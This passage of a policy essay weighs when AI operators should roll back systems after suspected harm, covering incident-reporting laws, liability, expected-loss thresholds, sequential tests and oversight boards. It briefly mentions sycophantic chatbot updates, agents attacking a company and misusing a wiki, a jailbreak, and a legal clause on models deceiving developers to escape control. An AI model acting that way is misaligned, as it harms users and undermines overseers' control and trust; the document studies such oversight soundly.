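- *A copy that can run again.* It needs the surrounding software and suitable hardware as well as the weights. If the system acted through other software, the copy also needs a stand-in for it, so that a repeated test does not send real emails or payments.

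The running copy matters because many AI systems choose their answers partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gave a dangerous answer and would do so 2 per cent of the time in the same conversation. An investigator who repeats the conversation once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing a harmless answer, and might wrongly conclude that the log is false. The investigator would have to repeat it 149 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If the versions from before and after an update were both saved, the investigator can run the conversation 1,000 times on each. About 20 dangerous answers from the new version and 2 from the old one would be good evidence that the update introduced most of the problem.

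A copy of the model is much less useful without its settings. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to other companies after retiring it from ChatGPT, but anyone testing it there lacks ChatGPT's instructions and the memory it had built up about a particular user.

Operators also need to save a random sample of ordinary interactions. If they keep only the conversations that preceded complaints, they will have nothing to compare them with, like the welfare offices that could not tell how often their models were wrong about people nobody checked. Chat logs can contain intimate details, so the sample should be no larger than the comparison needs, and few people should have access to it. The Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short when someone may discover a harm, or sue over it, years later.

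### Narrower triggers in other laws

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*, already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm, and a reasonable suspicion of cause is enough to start the ten-day period for a death.

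Companies seem to be inconsistent, both with each other and in their own decisions, about which incidents count as serious. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which thousands of its agents used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard (3,103 agents and 14,666 edits, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*). Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this did not obviously meet the definition, since nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed. Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents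 may not be. The doubt in the wiki case was about severity rather than cause, since it was fairly clear what the agents had done.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which are trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, counts only if it results in harm such as death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The developer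 must report this even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a lower threshold. It covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it required developers to report once they reasonably believed one had occurred. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

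If a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, Article 55 of the EU AI Act could require the provider to report the death within ten days on reasonable suspicion that the model contributed. California's SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report, even if the model were proven to have caused the death, because one death is far below the law's catastrophic threshold and nobody lost control of the model.

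### The case for acting before harm

Most of these reporting rules are triggered by harm that has already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, regard this as a design fault. They drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields to build eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. They classed five as needing escalation and two as needing an alert, and discarded the other three.

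Gomez and colleagues' argument is strongest where the developer can see the danger but not the result. For example, a company may notice that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but it will not see what that person does next. They would allow escalation before harm under three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

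The second condition is too strict for a duty to report. A 5 per cent chance of an attack that kills thousands is not a high probability, but it easily justifies a few hours' work on a report, which takes nothing away from users. The smallpox rule has no such condition, because a single case must be reported whether or not an epidemic is likely. A high probability makes more sense as a condition for withdrawing a useful system.

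The smallpox comparison is also weak because a laboratory can confirm smallpox with a test, whereas experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave real help with a weapon. If the trigger for reporting is vague, authorities could receive thousands of reports that call for no action, a danger the European Commission's draft also mentions. A short list of specific events would avoid most of these reports.

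Acting before harm is also different from acting when the cause is unclear. The first of the eight criteria is whether AI was a cause, with different levels of confidence. One discarded incident was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. So the framework would catch some dangers earlier, but it could still exclude a case for lack of evidence that AI was a cause.

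Another proposal from Gomez and colleagues fits the chatbot cases better. They point out that reporting laws cover single events, whereas psychological harm from chatbots may be a *standing condition*, small harms spread continuously over a large population. They would have companies monitor the rate of agreed warning signs and report when it rises above a set tolerance, as banks do with losses from fraud. An unexplained change in OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with possible psychosis or mania, rather than the estimate itself, would trigger a report.

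Setting the tolerance would be difficult. In a weekly count of 560,000, chance alone would rarely cause a change of more than about 1,500, or 0.3 per cent. A rise of 1 per cent would be statistically clear, but a new detection program or an influx of students could cause it just as easily as a worse model. The baseline can also drift: if a company reports only yearly rises of more than 10 per cent and resets the baseline each January, the rate can grow by 9 per cent a year and more than double in nine years without a report. Companies could solve much of this by keeping the baseline fixed and running the old and new detection programs side by side for a few weeks.

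The criticism that the law takes effect only after harm applies much more to the EU's reporting duties than to its duties to act. Articles 20, 26 and 79 can all require someone to change or suspend a system that has not hurt anyone. A deployer may therefore have to stop using a system before its provider has any serious incident to report.

### Proof for compensation

A person who wants compensation usually has to show that the system caused their own injury (specific causation), not just that it can cause such injuries (general causation). The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts must presume one or more of these in certain situations.

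A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

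In a hypothetical case, a user of an app that calculates insulin doses goes to hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. Tests show that the app doubles some doses when the phone changes time zone. Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court presumes that the fault caused the injury. The company might rebut this with a log showing that the user had not travelled and had received the correct dose. If it deleted the logs when it rolled the app back, it destroyed the best evidence for both sides.

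The "likely" standard brings the test for compensation closer to the one in Article 73, but it applies only to people who face excessive difficulty proving their claim, and only to certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the person who was refused a loan would have to claim under another law. The Commission proposed a separate directive with a presumption of cause for claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

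### A rollback as evidence in court

Companies may hesitate to roll a system back if a court could treat the rollback as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely prevents this in American federal courts. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use the measure to prove negligence or a defect. They can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer version was feasible if the company denies it.

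The protection covers only measures taken after the injury. OpenAI rolled back its flattering update in April 2025. The rule would limit how a person harmed that week could use the rollback as evidence, but someone harmed in July by the restored version could cite the rollback to show that OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Courts have also often admitted a company's internal investigation even when they excluded evidence of the repair that followed. A company could respond by rolling back quickly and writing down as little as possible, which would make the cause harder to establish.

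California's own rule is narrower. The state's supreme court decided in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective rather than whether the company was careless. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI, filed in a California court, includes strict liability claims, so evidence of OpenAI's later safeguards might be admissible there even though a federal court would exclude it.

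The EU directive, by contrast, requires courts to consider recalls and other safety measures when they decide whether a product was defective. Under its preamble, such a measure does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. A product is also not defective merely because a better version exists. Similarly, under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, incident reports are "not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis quotes it. A court would not be bound by that sentence but could follow its reasoning.

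The reasoning is sound, because if an operator rolls back whenever the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent, a rollback shows only that the operator thought the probability was at least that high. Treating it as proof would also discourage early action. In the first section's example, the break-even probability was 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If every rollback also exposes the operator to legal costs of 2 units a day, whether or not the system was harmful, the break-even probability rises to (1 + 2) / (1 + 9), or 0.3.

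## How to set a threshold for action

Legal costs are one of several things that shift a threshold in practice. The table compares eleven decisions, including one case where nobody has acted. Times run from the starting point in each row.

| Case | Who decided | Evidence at the time | Action | Time taken | Learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, 2025 | OpenAI | Users' complaints and examples of bad answers | Rollback | 4 days from launch | The restored version was sycophantic too |
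| GPT-4o, 2026 | OpenAI | Lawsuits over deaths (OpenAI cited low use) | Withdrawal from ChatGPT | Nearly 6 months from the Raine suit | Effect on users' health still unknown |
| Character.AI, 2025 | The company | Lawsuits, press reports, regulators' questions | No open-ended chat for under-18s | About a year from the Setzer suit | Settlements, so no jury weighed the cause |
| Michigan sepsis alerts, 2020 | Hospital committee | Nurses' complaints about too many alerts | Pause | 3 to 4 weeks from the first Covid-19 patient | The model was weak even with ordinary patients |
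| TruDi curette, 2023 | Acclarent | A measurable error in the displayed position | Restriction until a software repair | Not public | No proven link to an injury |
| TruDi machine learning | Manufacturer and FDA | At least 100 unconfirmed reports, no count of operations | None | More than 4 years from launch | Cause still unknown |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Tesla, under pressure from NHTSA | Hundreds of crashes, comparison with rival designs | Software recall | 28 months from the start of the investigation | Effect of the update still unclear |
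| Cruise, 2023 | California DMV | One crash and an incomplete account of it | Suspension of driverless permits | 22 days from the crash | Cruise admitted filing a false report |
| Dutch benefits model, 2019 | Benefits office | Complaints, a privacy inquiry, a shortage of staff | Model stopped | 31 months from the regulator's first tip | Harsh rules and officials did most of the damage |
| Swedish benefits model, 2025 | Social Insurance Agency | Inspectors' finding of unequal treatment, then journalists' analysis | Model stopped | About 7 years from the inspectors' finding | No ruling on whether it was lawful |
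| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Report of a jailbreak | Ban on foreign users, so Anthropic cut off everyone | 3 days from release | Severity still disputed; the model returned with a new filter |

### What moved the decisions

Severe harm did not consistently bring fast action in these eleven well-publicised cases, though they can't show how operators usually behave. OpenAI took four days to reverse an update whose only established fault was flattery, while Tesla issued its recall 28 months into an investigation that covered fatal crashes. Severity probably mattered most with Fable 5, because the government feared attacks that nobody could undo.

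Reversibility and a ready fallback better explain why some organisations acted. OpenAI could return to the previous month's model and Michigan's doctors could rely on their own judgement, and both could reverse their decision within days. The Swedish agency stopped its model once employers had begun to send the agency data on absences. But a good fallback isn't enough by itself. Tesla also had one, since its drivers could always have steered for themselves.

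Distrust of the operator shortened the Cruise case, since California could hardly rely on Cruise to report the next crash.

Similar evidence also led to different actions. Acclarent restricted the curette without a known injury, because anyone could measure the error, but nobody has restricted TruDi's machine-learning function despite at least 100 reports. Character.AI and OpenAI both faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, but only Character.AI closed its main feature to teenagers. The Dutch office stopped its model before the regulator had ruled, while the Swedish agency kept using its own for years after inspectors objected. In at least two of these pairs, the party that acted sooner also had less to lose, since Acclarent needed only a software repair and the Dutch office wanted its staff for other work.

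### Three rules for acting in doubt

People who think about these decisions tend to favour one of three rules: act on reasonable suspicion, act only once the system is shown to have caused the harm, or act on expected loss.

*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* argues for acting on reasonable suspicion. Studies link for-profit ownership of nursing homes to worse care, but they do not meet every test for cause. The paper argues that because the residents are so vulnerable, credible evidence of significant harm justifies preventive action by governments before there is conclusive proof. With AI, another reason to act on reasonable suspicion is that the operator usually holds the logs and usage figures, and so benefits from not investigating if critics have to prove cause. For example, nobody outside the companies can count TruDi operations or Autopilot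 miles.

One argument for requiring demonstrated cause before acting is that, among hundreds of millions of users, some deaths will always look suspicious, so a rule that acts on suspicion could remove almost any system. Wrongful removal also does lasting damage. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, warn that poor results will occur sooner or later by chance, and that a later inquiry may be unable to restore the lost confidence. Drug-safety teams therefore separate a signal, which is a reason to investigate, from a finding of cause. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* describes how they use Austin Bradford Hill's nine considerations to judge cause, for instance by checking whether several clinical trials of a drug show the same problem. An AI operator can seldom meet that test, because it has often replaced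 the model before anyone could run a second trial.

Supporters of expected loss reject a single standard of proof. In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) criticise researchers for treating Hill's list as a checklist for proving cause and ignoring the end of his lecture, where he argued for "differential standards before we convict". For example, he would have replaced a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on "fair" evidence. Phillips and Goodman conclude that policymakers should take an action if it brings a net benefit on average, whether or not the association is statistically significant. They criticise both waiting for proof of harm and restricting until there is proof of safety, because each rule bases the decision on what is not known, and the two differ only in the default action.

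Hill's morning-sickness example shows how this approach can go wrong. Phillips and Goodman point out that he assumed without support that a mistaken restriction would do little harm, and that one such drug, Bendectin, was popular before it was withdrawn and later rehabilitated. A calculation that omits users' losses will almost always favour removal.

### Where the rules part

All three rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is overwhelming, and supporters of all three could accept a filter that inconveniences almost nobody. The supporters disagree about taking severe action on middling evidence, and much of that disagreement is about the size of the two possible losses. Under the break-even formula, acting at a probability of 0.05 implies that a harmful system does 19 times as much damage a day as a wrongful removal, while waiting to be 95 per cent sure implies that the wrongful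 removal is 19 times worse. Either ratio could be right for some product, but neither is plausible for every product.

They also differ on whom to trust with the estimates. Calculating expected loss requires someone to estimate the probability and both losses, and a company with revenue at stake can skew all three. A rule such as "stop after any death that the system may have caused" is cruder but harder to manipulate. This is a good argument for using fixed triggers for the first, temporary response, but a weaker one for using fixed rules for permanent withdrawal, since by then outsiders have time to check the estimates.

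Finally, the suspicion rule assumes that the harm from waiting is hard to reverse, while the proof rule assumes this about the harm from acting unnecessarily. Deaths caused by an operator's delay can't be undone, but a small company may not recover either if its product is unavailable for a year. The argument for demanding proof is much weaker if the action is temporary and the operator actually lifts it.

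Expected loss is the best basis of the three because it can give a low threshold for adding a filter and a high one for withdrawing the system. The other two are best used as shortcuts when nobody can make the necessary estimates honestly or in time.

### A temporary rollback with a switching cost

The basic formula compares daily losses, so it leaves out the one-off losses from switching. Staff have to restore the old version, customers have to adjust their own software, and some users leave. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that shutting down or altering a model conflicts with the stability that researchers need to reproduce earlier results.

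Let *S* be the switching cost and *T* the number of days the rollback will last, which is usually the time the operator needs to find out more. As before, *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, and *H* and *B* are the net daily losses from keeping a harmful system and from removing a harmless one. Over *T* days, leaving the system alone has an expected cost of *pHT*. Rolling it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*BT* + *S*. Rollback is cheaper when

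*pHT* > (1 − *p*)*BT* + *S*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*) + *S* / ((*B* + *H*)*T*).

With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the first term is 0.1. If switching causes a one-time loss of 30 units and the rollback lasts 30 days, the second term is 30 / (10 × 30) = 0.1, so the threshold doubles to 0.2. The threshold is 0.53 for a one-week rollback and 0.13 for a 90-day one, because a longer rollback spreads the loss over more days. An operator who expects an answer within a week should therefore look for an action with a smaller one-time loss, such as switching off one feature.

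The formula sets the threshold slightly too high because it counts all of *S* against the rollback, even though the operator will have to switch anyway if the system turns out to be harmful. Counting *S* only when the system is harmless changes the condition to *pHT* > (1 − *p*)(*BT* + *S*), which lowers the threshold to 0.18 for the 30-day rollback and 0.37 for the one-week rollback. The original formula is safer when the operator might be able to repair the fault without switching.

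Keeping an old version ready to run lowers *S* and therefore the threshold. If preparation cuts *S* from 30 units to 3, the 30-day threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.11. An operator who has never rehearsed a rollback will have good reason to hesitate over one, but could have avoided this by rehearsing beforehand.

### When the size of the harm is uncertain

Operators usually know *H* even less well than *p*. Suppose that a harmful system has an 80 per cent chance of doing 2 units of harm a day and a 20 per cent chance of doing 37. Expected loss is proportional to *H*, so the right value to use is the average, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 37 = 9. The threshold for the 30-day rollback is then 0.2, as before. An operator who uses the most likely value, 2, will set the threshold at 0.67 and wait far too long, because most of the expected harm comes from the less likely case.

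Averaging the two thresholds is also a mistake. They are 0.67 and 0.05, and their weighted average is 0.54, still far above 0.2.

Fast monitoring can raise the threshold for action by making the average harm from waiting much lower. If harm of 37 units a day would be obvious by the second day, the operator could stop the system then and prevent the remaining 28 days of damage. This only works for harm that people can detect quickly. A welfare model, for example, can delay payments for years before anyone outside notices a pattern.

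One objection is that the numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how much harm a flattering chatbot does, and weighing a suicide against the loss of a conversation partner on the same scale requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from data. Putting guesses into a formula can also make them look like measurements.

All of that is true, but an operator who refuses to write numbers down still has to make the judgement. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the system is harmful and leaves it running. With *B*, *S* and *T* as above, that choice makes sense only if *H* is below about 5.7. Colleagues can then argue about whether the harm is less than six times the benefit, which is easier than arguing about whether the company is being responsible.

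Rough ranges are often enough. If *H* is between 5 and 20, the threshold for the 30-day rollback is between 0.33 and 0.1. An operator who puts *p* at 0.5 should roll back whatever the true value of *H*, and one who puts it at 0.03 should not. If *p* falls within the threshold range, the decision depends on *H*, so it is worth finding out more about *H* before arguing further over *p*. The objection does succeed against numbers chosen by a company with a stake in the decision after complaints have arrived, so someone else should choose them before then.

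### Counting reports as they arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and people want to check after each one whether there are now too many. Ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checking. Someone who keeps testing at the 5 per cent level after every new report is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a method for repeated checks. The tester compares two explanations by keeping a running score of how much better one fits the data than the other, and stops as soon as the score reaches an upper or lower boundary.

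Suppose an operator normally receives two reports of a certain harm a month and worries that the rate has tripled to six. If reports arrive independently, *n* reports in *t* months are 3*ⁿ* × *e*^(−4*t*) times as likely under the higher rate as under the normal one. The score is the logarithm of that ratio:

*n* ln 3 − 4*t*.

Each report raises the score by ln 3, or about 1.1, and each month lowers it by 4. The boundaries depend on the error rates the operator will tolerate. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real tripling, the upper boundary is ln(0.9 / 0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89 and the lower boundary is ln(0.1 / 0.95) = −2.25.

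Seven reports in the first month give 7 ln 3 − 4 = 3.69, which is above 2.89, so the test signals a tripling. Six give 2.59, so the operator has to keep counting. The table gives the totals for an operator who checks at the end of each of the first three months.

| Months so far | Rate looks normal | Keep counting | Rate looks tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 reports | 2–6 | 7 or more |
| 2 | 0–5 | 6–9 | 10 or more |
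| 3 | 0–8 | 9–13 | 14 or more |

An operator who checks after every report can react sooner. Three reports within the first three days would already cross the upper boundary.

The "normal" rate has to be adjusted as the number of users changes. If that number doubles, the operator should expect four reports a month, or twelve if reports per user have tripled. Seven reports in a month then score 7 ln 3 − 8 = −0.31, which is no cause for alarm. The test also doesn't show why reports have risen, and publicity alone could triple them.

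Wald's boundaries aren't enough to decide when to act, because they limit how often the test is wrong without accounting for how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the operator thought beforehand that there was a 5 per cent chance that the rate had tripled. Six reports in a month are 13.4 times as likely if the rate has tripled as if it hasn't changed, so they raise that probability to 0.41. If half of all such rises have a cause other than the system, the probability that the system is to blame is about 0.2, which is the threshold for the 30-day rollback. An operator might therefore reasonably roll back after six reports, even though under the test it would keep counting. Four reports might be enough to justify a filter that barely inconveniences users.

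A heart transplant programme in London shows what happens without a plan. St George's Hospital suspended it in September 2000 because more patients seemed to be dying. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten had died, but Poloniecki and colleagues later counted five deaths within 30 days among those ten. They also applied seven tests to all 371 operations. The death rate within 30 days was 21 per cent, against an assumed national average of 15 per cent. At the end of the series, three of the tests indicated too many deaths and four did not.

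Wald's test would have raised the alarm at operation 56, about ten years before the suspension, but nobody was running it. When people choose a test because results already look bad, its false-alarm rate can't be known. Poloniecki and colleagues also had trouble finding the national average, since published estimates ranged from about 9 to 12 per cent. One of the researchers was the hospital's medical director, so the hospital was partly examining itself, though the finding that the tests disagreed did not clear it of blame.

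A company that monitors a product for years also has to restart the test each time it reaches the lower boundary, and every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. For continuous monitoring, the average time between false alarms is a more useful measure. One of the seven tests would run for 3,662 operations on average before giving a false alarm, but would need only about 29 to detect a rise in deaths from 15 to 20 per cent.

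### Why small trials miss rare harm

A company may want to answer a rise in reports with a trial that found no problem. For rare harm, such a trial is nearly worthless unless it is enormous. Suppose a harm normally affects 1 user in 100,000 and the system doubles that to 2. For a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

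(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / 0.00001² = 2.35 million users.

Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. In a trial with 3,000 users in each group, they would most likely see no cases. By a standard rule of thumb, no cases among 3,000 people is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 3,000, which is 100 times the normal rate in this example. The operator would therefore learn almost nothing from an accurate report that researchers found no evidence of harm.

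Detecting a change in a common warning sign takes far fewer users than detecting a change in a rare harm. About 3,800 users per group would be enough to detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent in the share who lose a night's sleep to the product. But the operator must then show that the warning sign is connected to the rare harm, and a version that keeps people up late may not make anyone psychotic. A plausible connection should be enough to justify a temporary measure, since the operator can reverse the measure if the connection turns out to be weak.

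### Rolling back in random order

Large operators have millions of users, so they can run a rollback as a trial by restoring the old version for a randomly chosen half and comparing the two groups. Suppose that after two weeks, 450 of 100,000 users on the new version have shown a warning sign, compared with 300 of 100,000 on the old one. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and random selection rules out confounding.

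The comparison answers the version question, and also the fallback question if the old version is the fallback. It cannot show whether the whole product is harmful, because everyone is still using the product. It can also miss harm that takes months to appear or fade. Researchers have to compare people by the version they were assigned, regardless of what they then used, as in the test of Tesla's remedy.

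A half-rollback leaves half of users exposed to possible harm. With *p* = 0.3, *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the expected loss is 0.7 units a day for a full rollback and 1.7 for a half-rollback, so a two-week trial of the half-rollback adds 14 units. But if the operator rolls back fully and never learns whether the system is harmful, there is a 70 per cent chance that users lose a harmless system. The expected loss from that over a year is 0.7 × 365, or about 255 units, so on these figures the trial is well worth running.

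The people who bear those 14 units may see it differently. Medical researchers usually require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better for the participants. At a probability of 0.3 and with these losses, the operator already expects the old version to be better for users, so equipoise is doubtful. Most people would accept two more weeks of a product they were already using if the suspected harm were mild, such as flattery. If the product were suspected of causing deaths, those two weeks would be hard to defend, even if they lowered the total expected loss.

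It would be just as wrong when the people at risk never chose the product, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi, or cannot properly consent, such as children. Engineers should not expose anyone to risk to answer a question they could settle by running both versions on saved inputs.

An operator can learn about the system's effects without exposing people to a severe risk. It can roll back at once for children and anyone who has shown signs of crisis, and randomise the rollback among other users. Or it can roll back for everybody, investigate, and then randomise the order in which users get the system back. Comparing users who have it back with those still waiting gives the same information, when the operator has better grounds for thinking the system is safe.

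### Who should decide

Clinical trials have long had a way to deal with judges who have a stake in the result. In many trials, the sponsor appoints a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians. The board sees the results for each treatment group during the trial, which the sponsor and the treating doctors normally do not. It meets at set times, follows stopping guidelines written beforehand, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor usually makes the formal decision, but would find it hard to justify ignoring a recommendation to stop.

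An AI company could copy most of this. Its board would need direct access to logs and usage figures, the power to order a random sample or a replay, and the right to publish its recommendations. The main difference is speed, because a trial board can take days to meet, while a chatbot may have millions of conversations overnight. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how companies should share the authority to act and when a trigger should work automatically. A sensible division is to let on-call staff or software immediately take steps that are reversible and cause little disruption, and to require the board to confirm, extend or lift them within a few days. The board would decide on any long-lasting measures.

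Poloniecki and colleagues proposed a less independent group for hospitals, a standing committee of clinicians, senior managers and audit staff that monitors every death. Insiders understand the data better and are easier to assemble, but the managers would be judging a service that earns their hospital money. This conflict of interest is worse at an AI company with a single flagship product.

Few companies have described anything close to a trial board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored well for its internal Safety Advisory Group and for a board committee that can reverse management's decisions, though its leaders can also decide without the advisory group. Anthropic was the only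 company to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. All twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

### Triggers in company frameworks

These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, would be expected to state in advance what would make a company withdraw a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the research organisation METR updated in December 2025, finds conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. However, halting a planned launch is different from withdrawing a product that people already use, and the conditions may not be firm.

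Stelling and colleagues scored how firmly companies committed to halting when safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50 per cent, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its most dangerous capability level but did not address withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company might act more or less firmly than it writes.

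Some newer versions of company policies are weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may". Google DeepMind replaced a list of what it would monitor after launch with a general reference to monitoring. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy, although Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining why at length. The law may encourage vague commitments, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a commitment worded with "may" is hard to break.

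Most of the frameworks would also not have covered the cases in the table, since they mainly address catastrophes. xAI's threshold for misuse, for example, is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Of the eleven decisions, only the one on Fable 5 concerned a danger that the frameworks were mainly written for.

A useful trigger for ordinary harm would specify a measurement, a level, an action, a person and a deadline. To give an example with invented figures, a chatbot company might commit that if its chatbot encourages self-harm in more than 5 of every 100,000 sampled conversations about distress for two weeks running, the on-call safety lead will restore the previous version within 24 hours and the board will review the decision within five days. An outsider could check whether the company kept such a commitment.

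### From the first report to restoration

The following steps put these methods in a workable order.

1. Before launch, estimate *B*, *H* and *S* for each available action, name who may take it, and test the rollback. Record the normal rate of reports and choose the sequential test.
2. When a credible report arrives, save the evidence before changing anything, which should take minutes rather than days. Then take any step so cheap that its threshold has already been passed.
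3. Run the suspect version and the previous one on the same inputs. If the behaviour is a fault in itself, there is no need to wait for proof of injury.
4. Divide the reports by use, compare them with the base rate, and look for other changes at the same time, such as publicity or a new group of users.
5. Find out what people will use instead, and how much harm that does.
6. Estimate *p* as a range and compare it with the threshold for each action. Start with the mildest, and move to a more severe one only if the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra loss.
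7. Give the action an end date, and write down which findings would lift, extend or strengthen it.
8. Randomise the order of rollback or restoration where continued exposure is acceptable.
9. Repair the damage already done, including decisions that stay in force after the system is off.

Restoration needs its own threshold, because switching back costs something too. If it costs *R* and the system would then run for *D* days, restoring is worthwhile when

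*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*) − *R* / ((*B* + *H*)*D*).

With *B* = 1, *H* = 9, *R* = 30 and a year of use, *p* has to fall below about 0.09 to justify restoring the system, whereas it had to be above 0.2 to justify rolling back for 30 days. Between these thresholds, the operator should leave the system as it is, which also avoids switching back and forth with every new report.

If reports of harm drop off in the month after a rollback, this suggests that the withdrawn system was to blame, as when a patient improves after stopping a drug. The drop is therefore not a reason to restore that system. If reports continue at the same rate, the system was probably not to blame, and *p* should fall.

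Before restoring a system, the operator should be able to show four things:

- Investigators have either found the fault and repaired it, or gathered enough evidence to bring *p* below the restoration threshold.
- The version going back passes the saved cases that caused the concern, along with a broader set that checks for new faults.
- Someone is measuring a warning sign common enough to detect a relapse.
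- A person or board that does not depend on the product's revenue has agreed, and can stop the restoration.

The third condition matters most when the operator restores the system in stages. If only a tenth of users have it back, the two reports a month in the earlier example become one every five months, and even a tripling would bring only about one every seven weeks. Wald's test would take around ten months to detect the increase. An operator who sees no serious reports in the first fortnight has learned almost nothing from that, so the decision to restore the system to more users has to depend on the more common signs.
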